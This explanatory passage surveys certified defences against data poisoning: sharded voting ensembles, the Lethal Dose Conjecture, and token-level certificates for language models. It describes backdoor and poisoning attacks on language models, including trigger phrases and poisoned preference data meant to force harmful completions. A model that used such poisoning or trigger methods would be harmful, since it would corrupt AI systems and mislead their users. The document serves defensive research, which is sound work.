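Suppose 100 models give 70 votes to one class, 20 to another and 10 to a third. After 24 changes, the first class would still lead by at least 46 votes to 44, but 25 changes could force a tie at 45 each. The certified radius (the number of changes that the result provably withstands) is therefore 24 if a tie counts as a loss. Levine and Feizi's formula gives 25 if the winning class is listed before its rivals, because ties go to the class listed first.

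Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may hash to a different shard. One shard then loses the original and another gains the altered version. A radius of 24 therefore covers 24 inserted examples but only 12 altered ones.

The developer usually has only a training set that the attacker may already have poisoned. The proof still applies, because it holds for any two training sets that differ by at most *k* changes. If the attacker made no more than 24 changes, voting among models trained on the clean set would have produced the same answer.

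The proof also covers backdoors. A picture of a stop sign with a yellow sticker is an input like any other, and the models' votes on it determine its certified radius. The developer has to compute that radius separately, because it can't be inferred from the radius for the same sign without the sticker.

### An unchanged answer can be wrong

If 70 of the 100 models mistake a cat for a dog, the answer "dog" also has a certified radius of 24. The certificate shows that the attacker did not cause the mistake, but it does not correct it.

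Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given number of changes. Measuring it requires the true labels. A developer can compute the radius of any new answer, but the radius doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard image datasets: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column of the table gives the largest number of changes at which certified accuracy was still at least 50%.

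| Dataset | Shards | Clean accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Adding shards raises the largest possible radius, which is about half the number of models, but leaves each model with less training data. Digits are so simple that a model trained on 50 of them is right three times out of four, and the vote corrects most of the errors. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to classify. With 250 shards, each model trains on only 200 images, and the vote withstands fewer changes than with 50 shards because the models disagree more. Even in the best CIFAR-10 result, the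 vote withstands only nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set.

The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then learn general visual features from the full set of images, and the developer needs to split only the labels. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this version had a clean accuracy of 89.0% and withstood 392 changed labels. Voting reduces accuracy only slightly here, so the poor results for general attacks come mainly from training each model on too little data.

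### Getting more from the same data

Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that each change to the training data moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which is often too pessimistic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses each example to train several models so that the possible damage can be measured more precisely.

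Suppose the developer divides the data into 400 small parts instead of 100 shards, and trains each of 400 models on a different combination of four parts. Each model still trains on 1% of the data, and each example still reaches 1% of the models. The developer can now check how the four models that share an example voted. If three voted for the winner and one already voted for the runner-up, corrupting all four narrows the gap by 6 votes out of 400, which is equivalent to 1.5 votes out of 100, compared with 2 in the original method. The certificate assumes that the attacker poisons the parts where the damage would be greatest.

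Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. These gains required training 32 times as many models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changed how the models vote. The first round selects the two classes with the most votes. In the second, each model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. In the example with 70, 20 and 10 votes, the 10 models that chose the third class now vote for one of the top two. If 8 of them prefer the first-round leader, the second round ends 78 to 22, a gap that withstands 27 changed votes instead of 24.

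The attacker also has new options, such as eliminating the winner in the first round or replacing the runner-up with a class that would do better in the second. The certificate has to cover whichever attack needs the fewest changes. In the example, eliminating the winner in the first round would take 37 changes. If the winner would also beat the third class by at least 78 to 22, no attack needs fewer changes than making the original runner-up win the second round, and the radius is 27.

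A run-off requires no additional training. Adding it to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.79 points on MNIST, 4.73 on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 on GTSRB. For CIFAR-10, training on one GPU took about 3 hours without Finite Aggregation (250 models) and 47.3 hours with it (16 times as many models, trained on overlapping data). The version without Finite Aggregation sometimes certified more images against larger attacks. A run-off slightly lowers clean accuracy, because models that misclassified the input in the first round also vote in the second.

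Rezaei and colleagues also trained several models on each shard and averaged their scores, which makes each shard's vote less dependent on chance. The table compares certified accuracy for the same numbers of shards (1,200 for MNIST and 50 for the other two datasets).

| Method | Models trained, relative to the first row | MNIST, 300 changes | CIFAR-10, 10 changes | GTSRB, 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
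| Deep Partition Aggregation | 1 | 77.1% | 46.4% | 74.2% |
| Finite Aggregation | 16 | 78.9% | 48.9% | 74.7% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 16 | 80.3% | 51.2% | 75.6% |
| Averaged models with run-off | 16 | 81.8% | 52.7% | 77.8% |

The largest gain in the paper is 27.7 points over Finite Aggregation, on CIFAR-10 with 20 changes and 32 models per shard. Most of that gain comes from the averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.7 points on that dataset. The result is also odd, because going from 16 to 32 models per shard raised certified accuracy from 27.5% to 47.6% in that setting but added less than half a point on GTSRB with 50 shards. Researchers should replicate it before developers rely on it.

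### One poisoned training set for all inputs

Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could poison the training set differently for each test input, but a real attacker must use the same poisoned training set for all of them. If an attacker could make the ensemble misclassify either of two test inputs, but not both at once, certified accuracy on those inputs would be 0%, even though the ensemble would always classify at least one of them correctly.

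Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, computed collective certificates, which are proven upper bounds on how many answers a single attack can change. They searched for the set of models whose corruption would do the most damage across the whole test set. An exact search takes too long for image datasets, so they divided the test set into groups and added up the worst case for each group. This can overstate the damage but never understate it. On CIFAR-10, with 50 models and 10 changes to the training data, the number of answers guaranteed to be correct rose from 4,705 to 5,113 out of 10,000 with the same models.

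A collective certificate does not identify which answers are safe. It is still useful to a company that sorts millions of photographs and cares about its overall error rate. But if a competitor wants to send a supplier's emails to the spam folder, the supplier needs a certificate for those particular emails.

Chen and colleagues also showed why the hash matters. In ordinary bagging, an older method, each model gets a random sample of the training set, so some examples appear in several samples. An attacker who poisons those examples can affect many models at once. With 50 samples of CIFAR-10, five changes were enough to remove every guarantee.

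### Models that a single change can't flip

All these certificates treat the models as black boxes and assume that one change is enough to take control of a model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption for attackers who change only labels. They calculated how many labels an attacker would have to change in each shard to flip its model's vote, then used these counts to find the fewest label changes that would alter the ensemble's answer.

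Splitting the training data among more models can reduce robustness if each model is already hard to corrupt. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten models withstood a median of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 models of the same type withstood 173. On MNIST, the figures were 356 for 12 models and 82 for 1,200. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than an ensemble.

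The comparison applies to only one type of network, and Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models, which had withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, used a different type. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't cover inserted examples, which are the main concern with web data.

### How much poison could any defence withstand?

The improvements so far are modest, and a much better defence may not be possible. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that if a task needs at least *n* clean examples for an accurate answer, no defence trained on *N* examples can tolerate more than on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones.

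The number *n* is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method gets a particular input right with at least a fixed probability. Under the conjecture, an attacker can reduce any learning method's probability of a correct answer to that of a random guess by changing, on average, at most Θ(*N*/*n*) examples, where Θ means "in proportion to", with an unspecified constant. The attacker knows how clean data is distributed and can add and remove examples.

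If a task takes *n* examples to learn and one in *n* training examples is poisoned, a random sample of *n* will contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner may not get a clean sample of the size it needs. For a training set of 50,000 and a task that needs 1,000 examples, the limit would be around 50 poisoned examples.

Levine and Feizi's proof shows that a defence can reach this order of magnitude. If a developer makes *N*/*n* shards of *n* examples each, the resulting models are accurate enough to produce a clear majority, and the certified radius grows in proportion to *N*/*n*. The conjecture is that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

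The conjecture has been proved for three artificial problems. In the first, each class corresponds to exactly one input, and the learner has to match them. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner can only memorise their labels. In the third, the examples of each class form a round cloud of points, with the same spread for every class. In each case, the share of poison that defeats every defence is inversely proportional to the number of clean examples needed to learn the task.

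They also proved a more general result that supports the conjecture. Suppose training data could come from either of two sources, and the probability of any event differs between them by at most a small amount δ, with some event reaching that difference. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the sources apart. An attacker can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other by changing an average of δ*N* examples. This does not prove the conjecture for photographs or text, where nobody knows *n* or which learning method needs the fewest examples.

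An earlier defence, which classifies an image by finding the most similar training images, looked like a possible counterexample. It withstood far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when the user could accept low clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues then replaced the neural network in each shard with a similar rule, and Deep Partition Aggregation became about as robust as the earlier defence. As the conjecture predicts, the advantage had come from a classification method that needs fewer examples, not from a better way of resisting poison.

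The limit applies to attacks on a particular input. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), it overestimates what indiscriminate attacks can do. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves limits for targeted attacks that hold for every learning method, including randomised ones, when the attacker controls less than 1/*d* of the data. Here *d* measures how many different patterns the family of classifiers can represent.

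If the conjecture is right, the best way to strengthen a vote is to find models that learn from fewer examples. The researchers tested this with data augmentation, training on automatically altered copies of each image. Their CIFAR-10 models needed half as many images to be equally accurate, so the researchers could use twice as many shards. The vote withstood about twice as many changes at a similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, the models needed a quarter to a third as many images, and the vote withstood more than three times as many changes.

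### The price on larger datasets

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested Deep Partition Aggregation on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. A single model trained on all the images was 52.5% accurate. Splitting the images among three models lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and splitting them among 16 lowered it to 18.3%. Sixteen models can withstand at most seven changes to the training data, or eight if the tie rule helps, so the developer would give up about two thirds of the accuracy for very little protection.

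Splitting the data reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. When the system could name 100 classes and only had to include the right one, the single model succeeded 97.0% of the time and the 16 models 83.2%. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many shards a task allows by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A developer can find how many examples a model needs by training a few models on small portions of the data.

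Computing time was less of a problem. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for smaller shards, and training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. But classifying 50,000 images took 77.9 seconds instead of 13.6.

Splitting the training data also lowers accuracy on data other than photographs. When *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applied the same method to networks of linked items, clean accuracy dropped to just over 20% with 100 shards. The paper proposes recovering some of the loss by training models partly on labels they predict themselves.

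### What 250 documents would cost in pretraining

To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, as many as in the study by Souly and colleagues, the vote needs a gap of

2 × 250 + 1 = 501.

Even if every model gives the same answer, the developer has to train 501 of them. The 13-billion-parameter model in that study learned from 260 billion tokens. Divided among 501 shards, this leaves

260 billion / 501 ≈ 519 million tokens per model.

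At 20 tokens per parameter, 519 million tokens are enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. The smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 600 million parameters. Models also rarely agree completely. If the winning answer got 70% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the developer would need 1,002 models, each trained on about 259 million tokens.

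This is impractical because the small models would be very weak, and voting doesn't make up for that. On ImageNet, voting raised the accuracy of the 16 models from 10.9% individually to 18.3% together, still far below the 52.5% of the single model. Computation is not the obstacle. The small models would process the same 260 billion tokens in total, with networks a five-hundredth of the size, so training all of them would take roughly a five-hundredth of the computation. Together they would have about 13 billion parameters, so running them all would take about as much computation as running the single large model.

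The developer would also have to keep the data in one shard from affecting models trained on other shards through any other part of the process. Developers usually build the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, from a sample of the whole corpus, so an attacker who influenced the tokeniser could affect all 501 models. Removing near-duplicates can cause a similar problem, because an inserted document may lead the software to delete a genuine one from another shard. The developer would have to count that deletion as a second change.

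It takes less compute to start from one pretrained model and split only the fine-tuning data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to generated text in this setting, using 20 models and a dataset of human preferences. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, and poison in the shared pretrained model could affect every vote.

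### Why more data can help a vote

Adding clean text barely protects an ordinary model from a backdoor, because the model still trains on all 250 poisoned documents. With a vote, the developer can use the extra text to train more models, each on its own shard. The 250 documents can enter at most 250 shards, so they can affect at most 250 models no matter how many the developer trains.

The developer can therefore make each shard just large enough to train a useful model and add shards as the corpus grows. A model with 600 million parameters needs about 12 billion tokens, so 501 of them would need about 6 trillion. With 13 billion parameters each, 501 models would need about 130 trillion tokens. Doubling the corpus doubles the number of models and roughly doubles the certified radius, in line with the *N*/*n* scaling in the Lethal Dose Conjecture.

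A larger corpus helps only if the attacker's documents don't multiply as fast as the clean ones. If they make up a fixed share of the corpus, the poison grows with it and the advantage disappears. Documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so a shard of 519 million tokens would hold about 309,000 of them. Even a unanimous vote could then withstand only one poisoned document in about 620,000. Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments could reach 0.13% of a training set, which is about 800 times that share.

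In practice, a vote may withstand more than its certificate guarantees, because one poisoned example seldom compromises a model. Wang and Feizi tested this with backdoors far beyond the certified limit. When they marked 3,843 training images with a single black pixel, the attack succeeded 80.9% of the time against a single model and 2.1% against a vote of 16. A large black square was much harder to resist. With 128 marked images, or about eight per shard, voting reduced the success rate only from 95.0% to 83.5%. With 32, or about two per shard, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 22.5%.

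Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned images in each shard but leaves their share about the same. If the share determined whether a backdoor worked, the vote would have given no protection beyond its certificate. Wang and Feizi's results therefore fit the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

In the language-model study, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor. If the same held for every model in an ensemble of 501 that voted unanimously, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 251 models with more than 100 documents each, or over 25,000 in total. Nobody has tested this, and models as small as 26 million parameters might need fewer documents. An attacker might also find poison that, like the black square, works with only a handful of examples per model.

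To succeed with only 25,000 documents, the attacker would also have to get them into the right 251 shards. A simple hash such as the sum of pixel values makes this easier, because anyone can compute it in advance. Wang and Feizi multiply each value by a random weight before summing, so an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't predict where an example will go. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the weights, because the proof assumes that every poisoned example lands where it does the most harm.

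## Can such guarantees cover text written by language models?

The certificates for images cover a single answer from a short list, such as one of 43 traffic signs. A language model writes its response one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens.

If each model in an ensemble wrote a complete response and each response counted as a vote, most responses would get a single vote. "Sorry, I can't help with that" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" mean the same thing but would count as different votes. No guarantee is possible without a gap in votes between the top two responses.

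Voting on each token separately avoids this problem, but each vote then depends on the results of the earlier ones. If poisoning changes the third token, all the models choose the fourth token based on different preceding text, so the developer's original vote count for the fourth token no longer applies.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) developed certificates that address both problems. Like Levine and Feizi, they train one model per shard and make the pessimistic assumption that changing one example in a shard gives the attacker control of that shard's model.

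### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker call a response stable for a budget of *k* if no *k* changes to the training data can alter any of its tokens, up to a chosen length. They call it valid if no *k* changes can make the ensemble produce a harmful output the developer has specified.

Stability is often stricter than a developer needs. If poisoning makes a chatbot answer "I cannot" instead of "I can't", its output is no longer stable, but the change is harmless. A validity guarantee allows such changes, but the developer has to know in advance which outputs to rule out.

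Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, and the attacker wants the reply to begin with "Sure".

| First token | Votes | Votes after the cheapest successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 8 | 5 |
| I | 7 | 5 |
| As | 4 | 4 |
| Sure | 1 | 6 |

The result has no certified stability, because moving one vote from "Sorry" to "I" changes the winning word. But "I" probably begins a refusal too, as in "I can't help with that".

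Making "Sure" win is harder. Moving four votes from "Sorry" to "Sure" would put "Sure" ahead of "Sorry" by 5 to 4, but "I" would win with 7, so the attacker has to take votes from both. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the fewest vote changes needed. It moves votes to the target from the leading token until that token is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on. In the example this requires five changes, three from "Sorry" and two from "I", so the certified radius for validity is 4.

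The same result can be written as a formula. If token *c* has *V*꜀ votes and the target has *v*, the attacker needs the smallest *k* for which

Σ max(0, *V*꜀ − *v* − *k* + 1) ≤ *k*,

where the sum runs over all tokens except the target. The left side counts the votes that the attacker must take from tokens that would otherwise match or beat the target, and the attacker has *k* votes to take. For *k* = 4 the left side is 7, which is too many. For *k* = 5 it is 5.

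### From one token to a conversation

To certify a longer response, the ensemble can vote on one token at a time and compute a radius for each position. The radius of the whole response is the smallest of these. If four tokens have radii of 9, 8, 3 and 6, the response withstands three changes. With only three changes the attacker can't alter the first token, so the models predict the second from the same preceding text as before. The attacker therefore can't alter the second token either, and the same reasoning applies to the rest. Extending a response can lower its radius but never raise it.

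For validity, the developer gives the models the start of a harmful phrase, such as "mix bleach with", and calculates how many changes would make them continue with "ammonia". Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest radius of any position. This is cautious because an attacker who wants the complete phrase has to win the vote at every position, including the hardest.

Voting on each token is slow, since no model can continue until all of them have voted. The ensemble can instead vote on phrases, with each model writing, say, five tokens on its own and the most common phrase winning. Checking validity then takes about a fifth as much computation. But votes may be split among phrases that mean the same thing in different words, and this is more likely with longer phrases.

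In Ghitu and Wicker's tests with five-token phrases, later phrases often had larger radii than earlier ones. The models tended to fall back on stock refusals, and the researchers think the small amount of training data in each shard strengthened this tendency. A large radius can therefore result from models giving generic responses.

The last certificate covers several prompts at once. An attacker who has planted dangerous advice about chemicals may also need the model to confirm it when the user asks "Are you sure?", so the same changes to the training data have to change both replies. Ghitu and Wicker adapted the collective certificates of Chen and colleagues to calculate how many of a set of replies a single attack could change. As with images, the result doesn't identify which replies are safe, and it doesn't help a user who never asks the second question.

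### Choosing among 150 tools

The largest certified radius comes from a test in which an AI agent chose which external tool to call. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples, which used 150 common tools, into 500 shards of 100 examples each. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on each shard. They counted any other valid tool call as harmful.

The median certified radius was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training data. This is the largest radius possible with 500 votes, so in at least half of the test cases all or nearly all the models made the same choice. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data.

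The 0.5% figure applies to examples that the attacker inserts or removes. Since an altered example can count as two changes, a radius of 249 may cover only 124 altered examples, or about 0.25% of the data.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them all in parallel could bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but would require far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three of the model's 16 layers. The first 13 layers are then the same in every copy, so much of the computation is done only once, and responses came almost six times as fast. But accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

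This test is closer to image classification than to writing. The agent picks from a list of 150 tools, so hundreds of models can easily agree. The agent also counts as accurate whenever it picks the right tool, even if it then, for example, emails the wrong person.

### How quickly the guarantee shortens in free text

For ordinary conversation, Ghitu and Wicker used a public dataset in which people had marked the better of two responses. They divided it into 20 shards and trained three open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, to favour the preferred responses. The table shows the average number of tokens at the start of a response that were certified as stable when the ensemble used a run-off vote.

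| Changes to the training data | OLMo (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 1.5 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Against one changed training example, the guarantee covers only about eight tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence. Against five, it covers three or four tokens, compared with between 1.3 and 2.1 without the run-off.

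The run-off helped much more here than it had on images. At nine changes, Gemma's first token was stable on 42.4% of prompts with the run-off, up from 9.6% without it. This is surprising, because an ensemble of 20 models withstands nine changes only if at least 19 of them vote for the winner in the second round.

Validity lasted longer. Each prompt in the dataset came with two responses, one harmless and one more helpful but possibly unsafe, and the researchers treated the second as the output to prevent. They made the test harder by assuming the model had already written the beginning of the unsafe response. The certificate ruled out the unsafe continuation for an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one change, and 8 or 9 tokens against nine changes.

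The collective certificates gave much better results, which are hard to reconcile with the individual ones. At nine changes, Gemma's first token was certified as valid on 26.2% of prompts individually but 95.5% collectively, so one attack should break at most 4.5% of the prompts.

But an attacker who controls nine of the 20 models can give the harmful token nine votes on every prompt. Another token can then win only if at least nine of the other 11 models choose it. In the individual results, controlling seven models was enough to break 34% of the prompts, so the models must have disagreed a good deal on those prompts. Even nine models picked at random should break most of them, which is roughly a quarter of all prompts. Someone should check the collective figures before a developer relies on them.

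### A test with an actual attack

Ghitu and Wicker also ran an attack from PoisonBench, a collection of poisoning tests for language models. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that ending a prompt with "What do you think?" would make the model mention immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. They measured success as the increase in these mentions compared with a model trained on clean data.

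Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. The strongest attack, which made OLMo mention Tesla, succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. Qwen's mentions of immigration fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. None of the certificates applies here, because poison on this scale reaches every shard.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from voting. The researchers trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 voting models for 250, so that the total number of steps was equal. Each voting model therefore saw the same share of poisoned data but had much less time to learn from it. Testing one of the 20 models on its own would separate the effect of voting from the effect of shorter training.

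### Poison that the certificate doesn't count

The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data, not the pretrained model that all the copies share. If an attacker planted a backdoor during pretraining and it survived fine-tuning, all 500 models might give the attacker's answer, and the certified radius would then be at its maximum. Nobody has shown that the method works for large models either. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters.

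A validity certificate also covers only the wording the developer specified. Ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "add some ammonia to the bleach", and a dangerous answer can begin with "Certainly" instead of "Sure". The developer can list several harmful outputs but not every paraphrase.

Triggers are a separate problem because a prompt with a trigger has its own radius, as a stop sign with a sticker does, which a developer can't compute during testing without knowing the trigger. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the threats that remain open.

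Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, treat the attacker's ability to alter the input as a separate part of the threat model. In their method, a model's vote counts only if a second proof shows that no small change to the input could change the vote. The other models abstain, and the certificate treats each abstention as a vote the attacker might win. On images and malware, this reduced the average success of two known backdoor attacks from 90.2% to 0.7% and from 66.4% to 2.2%. The proof requires a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, which is easier to set for a sticker on a photograph than for a prompt the attacker writes.

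*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) provides a certificate for text that covers triggers in both the training data and the input. It splits up the words instead of the examples. A hash assigns each word to the same group wherever it appears, and one classifier learns from each group. A two-word trigger can then reach at most two classifiers, however many poisoned examples contain it. In one test on film reviews, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against TextGuard, compared with over 90% against every earlier defence tested.

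TextGuard can only assign labels, such as "positive" or "negative". Each of its classifiers gets only a fraction of a text's words, sorted into a fixed order so that an attacker can't use sentence structure as a trigger. Such input is often enough to judge a review's tone, but a model can't learn to write sentences from it.

### When one supplier poisons everything

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) object in *Defense via Consensus* that a budget counted in examples doesn't fit an attacker who is one of the data suppliers. If a dishonest supplier provided 5,000 of the 50,000 tool-calling examples, a hash would spread them over all 500 shards, about ten in each, and the certificate for 249 changes would be useless.

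Narang and colleagues instead train a separate model on each supplier's data and have the models write new training responses together. At each step, they take the lowest probability any model gives each possible next token, then rescale these values to add up to 1. If one of two models gives a token a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.001, its score before rescaling is 0.001, whereas averaging would give about 0.48. They then train a new model on the responses, so the user runs only one model.

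They tested this with suppliers whose data all taught models to end every response with a joke. Each supplier's data also taught its own unwanted habit, such as opening with "Eagle:" or preferring pandas. The final model kept the jokes and largely dropped the other habits. The method assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than any one unwanted behaviour, so it can fail if several suppliers copy from the same poisoned source.

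These results are experimental and do not provide a certificate. Training a single model on an ensemble's responses would preserve a guarantee only if every response were certified and the attacker could not change the prompts. Certifying every response is still a long way off, because the stable prefixes are only eight tokens long.

### Agreement without identical wording

Another approach compares the probabilities that models assign to a complete response, so the models don't have to write the same words. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a procedure that uses a group of models and either returns a response or abstains. It proves that the procedure's risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group, even if the user doesn't know which models those are. The procedure works only if the safe models assign reasonable probability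 to some of the same responses. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a version that never abstains and excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for the task.

Both methods rely on some models in a group being safe, but neither proves this from the training data. Sharding could make that proof possible for the fine-tuning data, because it limits how many models an attacker can corrupt.

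### Limiting the effect of each preference label

For preference data, another proposal avoids running many models. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses up to *K* labels, marking the worse response as preferred. In the simplified models they study, reversing a label shifts that example's gradient by a fixed amount, which the developer can calculate before training without knowing which labels are false. The developer then deletes the *K* examples where a reversal would matter most.

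With *N* examples, and *s*ⱼ as the *j*-th largest of these shifts, the average gradient differs from the one on clean data by at most

(*K*·*s*₍K+1₎ + *s*₁ + … + *s*₍K₎)/*N* + *K*·*s*₍K+1₎/(*N* − *K*).

The first term is the error that the deletions can cause, and the second is the effect of the false labels that remain. Under further assumptions, this also limits how much the trained model can differ from one trained on clean data, however long training lasts. But the limit can be loose, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular word of a response stays the same.

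The proof covers reversed labels but not inserted examples. It also requires a model that learns only how to weight fixed features of the text, whereas a language model normally learns the features as well. Yang and colleagues have tried the method on small neural networks but describe those experiments as preliminary.

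## Can a single, normally trained model be given a guarantee?

Voting lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Researchers have also tried to prove a limit on how much poison can change a single model trained on all of it. This is harder because each parameter update depends on all the earlier ones, so a poisoned sample can affect the rest of training. Most of these methods either work only for very simple models or greatly overestimate the damage. Others add noise to training and can only limit how likely an attack is to succeed.

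### A limit on the average loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a developer who removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier, which decides by adding up weighted features of the input. They calculated how high an attacker could push the classifier's average loss, a measure of how badly it fits the data. If the attacker adds a fraction *p* of poisoned samples, the loss on clean data is at most

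(average loss of θ on clean data) + *p* × (highest loss of θ on any sample the filter accepts),

where θ can be any setting of the parameters. The developer uses the θ that gives the lowest total.

The bound holds because training minimizes the combined loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's combined loss can't be higher than that of any other parameters θ. Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and at most 0.5 on any sample that passes the filter. With 3% poison, the trained model's combined loss is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.065, wherever the attacker places the poisoned samples.

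The bound applies to new data under two assumptions: the classifier does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and the filter removes few clean examples that matter. Training must also reliably find the lowest loss. This holds for linear classifiers with the usual loss functions, but an attacker might steer a neural network into a poor solution that training can't leave. Calculating the bound also requires the clean data, which a developer with a poisoned dataset doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the bound to compare filters during design, on datasets known to be clean.

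With an ideal filter that knew the true average of each class, the certified error rate was at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish, even with 30% poison. The strongest attacks tested reached only 4%. A real filter has to estimate the averages from data that may be poisoned. With such a filter, the digits were still safe with up to 5% poison, but 30% poison raised the error rate from 1% to 40%. Film reviews were much harder to protect because they have tens of thousands of mostly irrelevant features that an attacker can use. Even with the ideal filter, 3% poison raised their error rate from 12% to 23%.

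### Tracking the range of every parameter

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also works for neural networks. It calculates the lowest and highest values each parameter could have after every training step, given any attack within a stated limit. To keep these ranges finite, the developer clips each example's gradient, limiting every component to between −κ and κ.

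Suppose a batch has *b* examples, of which the attacker may have replaced *n*. For each parameter, the average gradient then lies between

(sum of the *b* − *n* smallest gradients − *n*κ) / *b* and (sum of the *b* − *n* largest gradients + *n*κ) / *b*.

The lower limit assumes the attacker swapped the examples with the largest gradients for ones with a gradient of −κ, and the upper limit assumes the attacker swapped those with the smallest gradients for ones with a gradient of κ.

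Take a parameter that starts at 0.50, a learning rate of 0.1, κ = 1 and a batch of four examples with gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Without poison, the average gradient is 0.4 and the parameter moves to 0.46. If the attacker may have replaced one example, the limits are

(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 1) / 4 = 0 and (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 0.6.

The parameter therefore ends up between 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.44 and 0.50 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.50.

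At the next step, the gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on parameters that now have ranges. If each of the four gradients could be 0.1 higher or lower than before, the average would lie between −0.075 and 0.675. The parameter would then lie between 0.3725 and 0.5075, a range more than twice as wide as after the first step.

The calculated range can never shrink. In real training, a parameter that is too high usually gets a gradient that pushes it back down. The method ignores this correction because it combines the highest possible parameter value with the lowest possible gradient, even if the two can't occur together. It also assumes the attacker can replace different examples for each parameter, and a new set of *n* in every batch. If each step widened the range by only 0.06, as the first one did, the range would be 6 wide after 100 steps, which is too wide to tell us almost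 anything about a parameter that started at 0.50. Large batches slow the widening because each poisoned example has less influence on the average. Training for fewer steps also helps.

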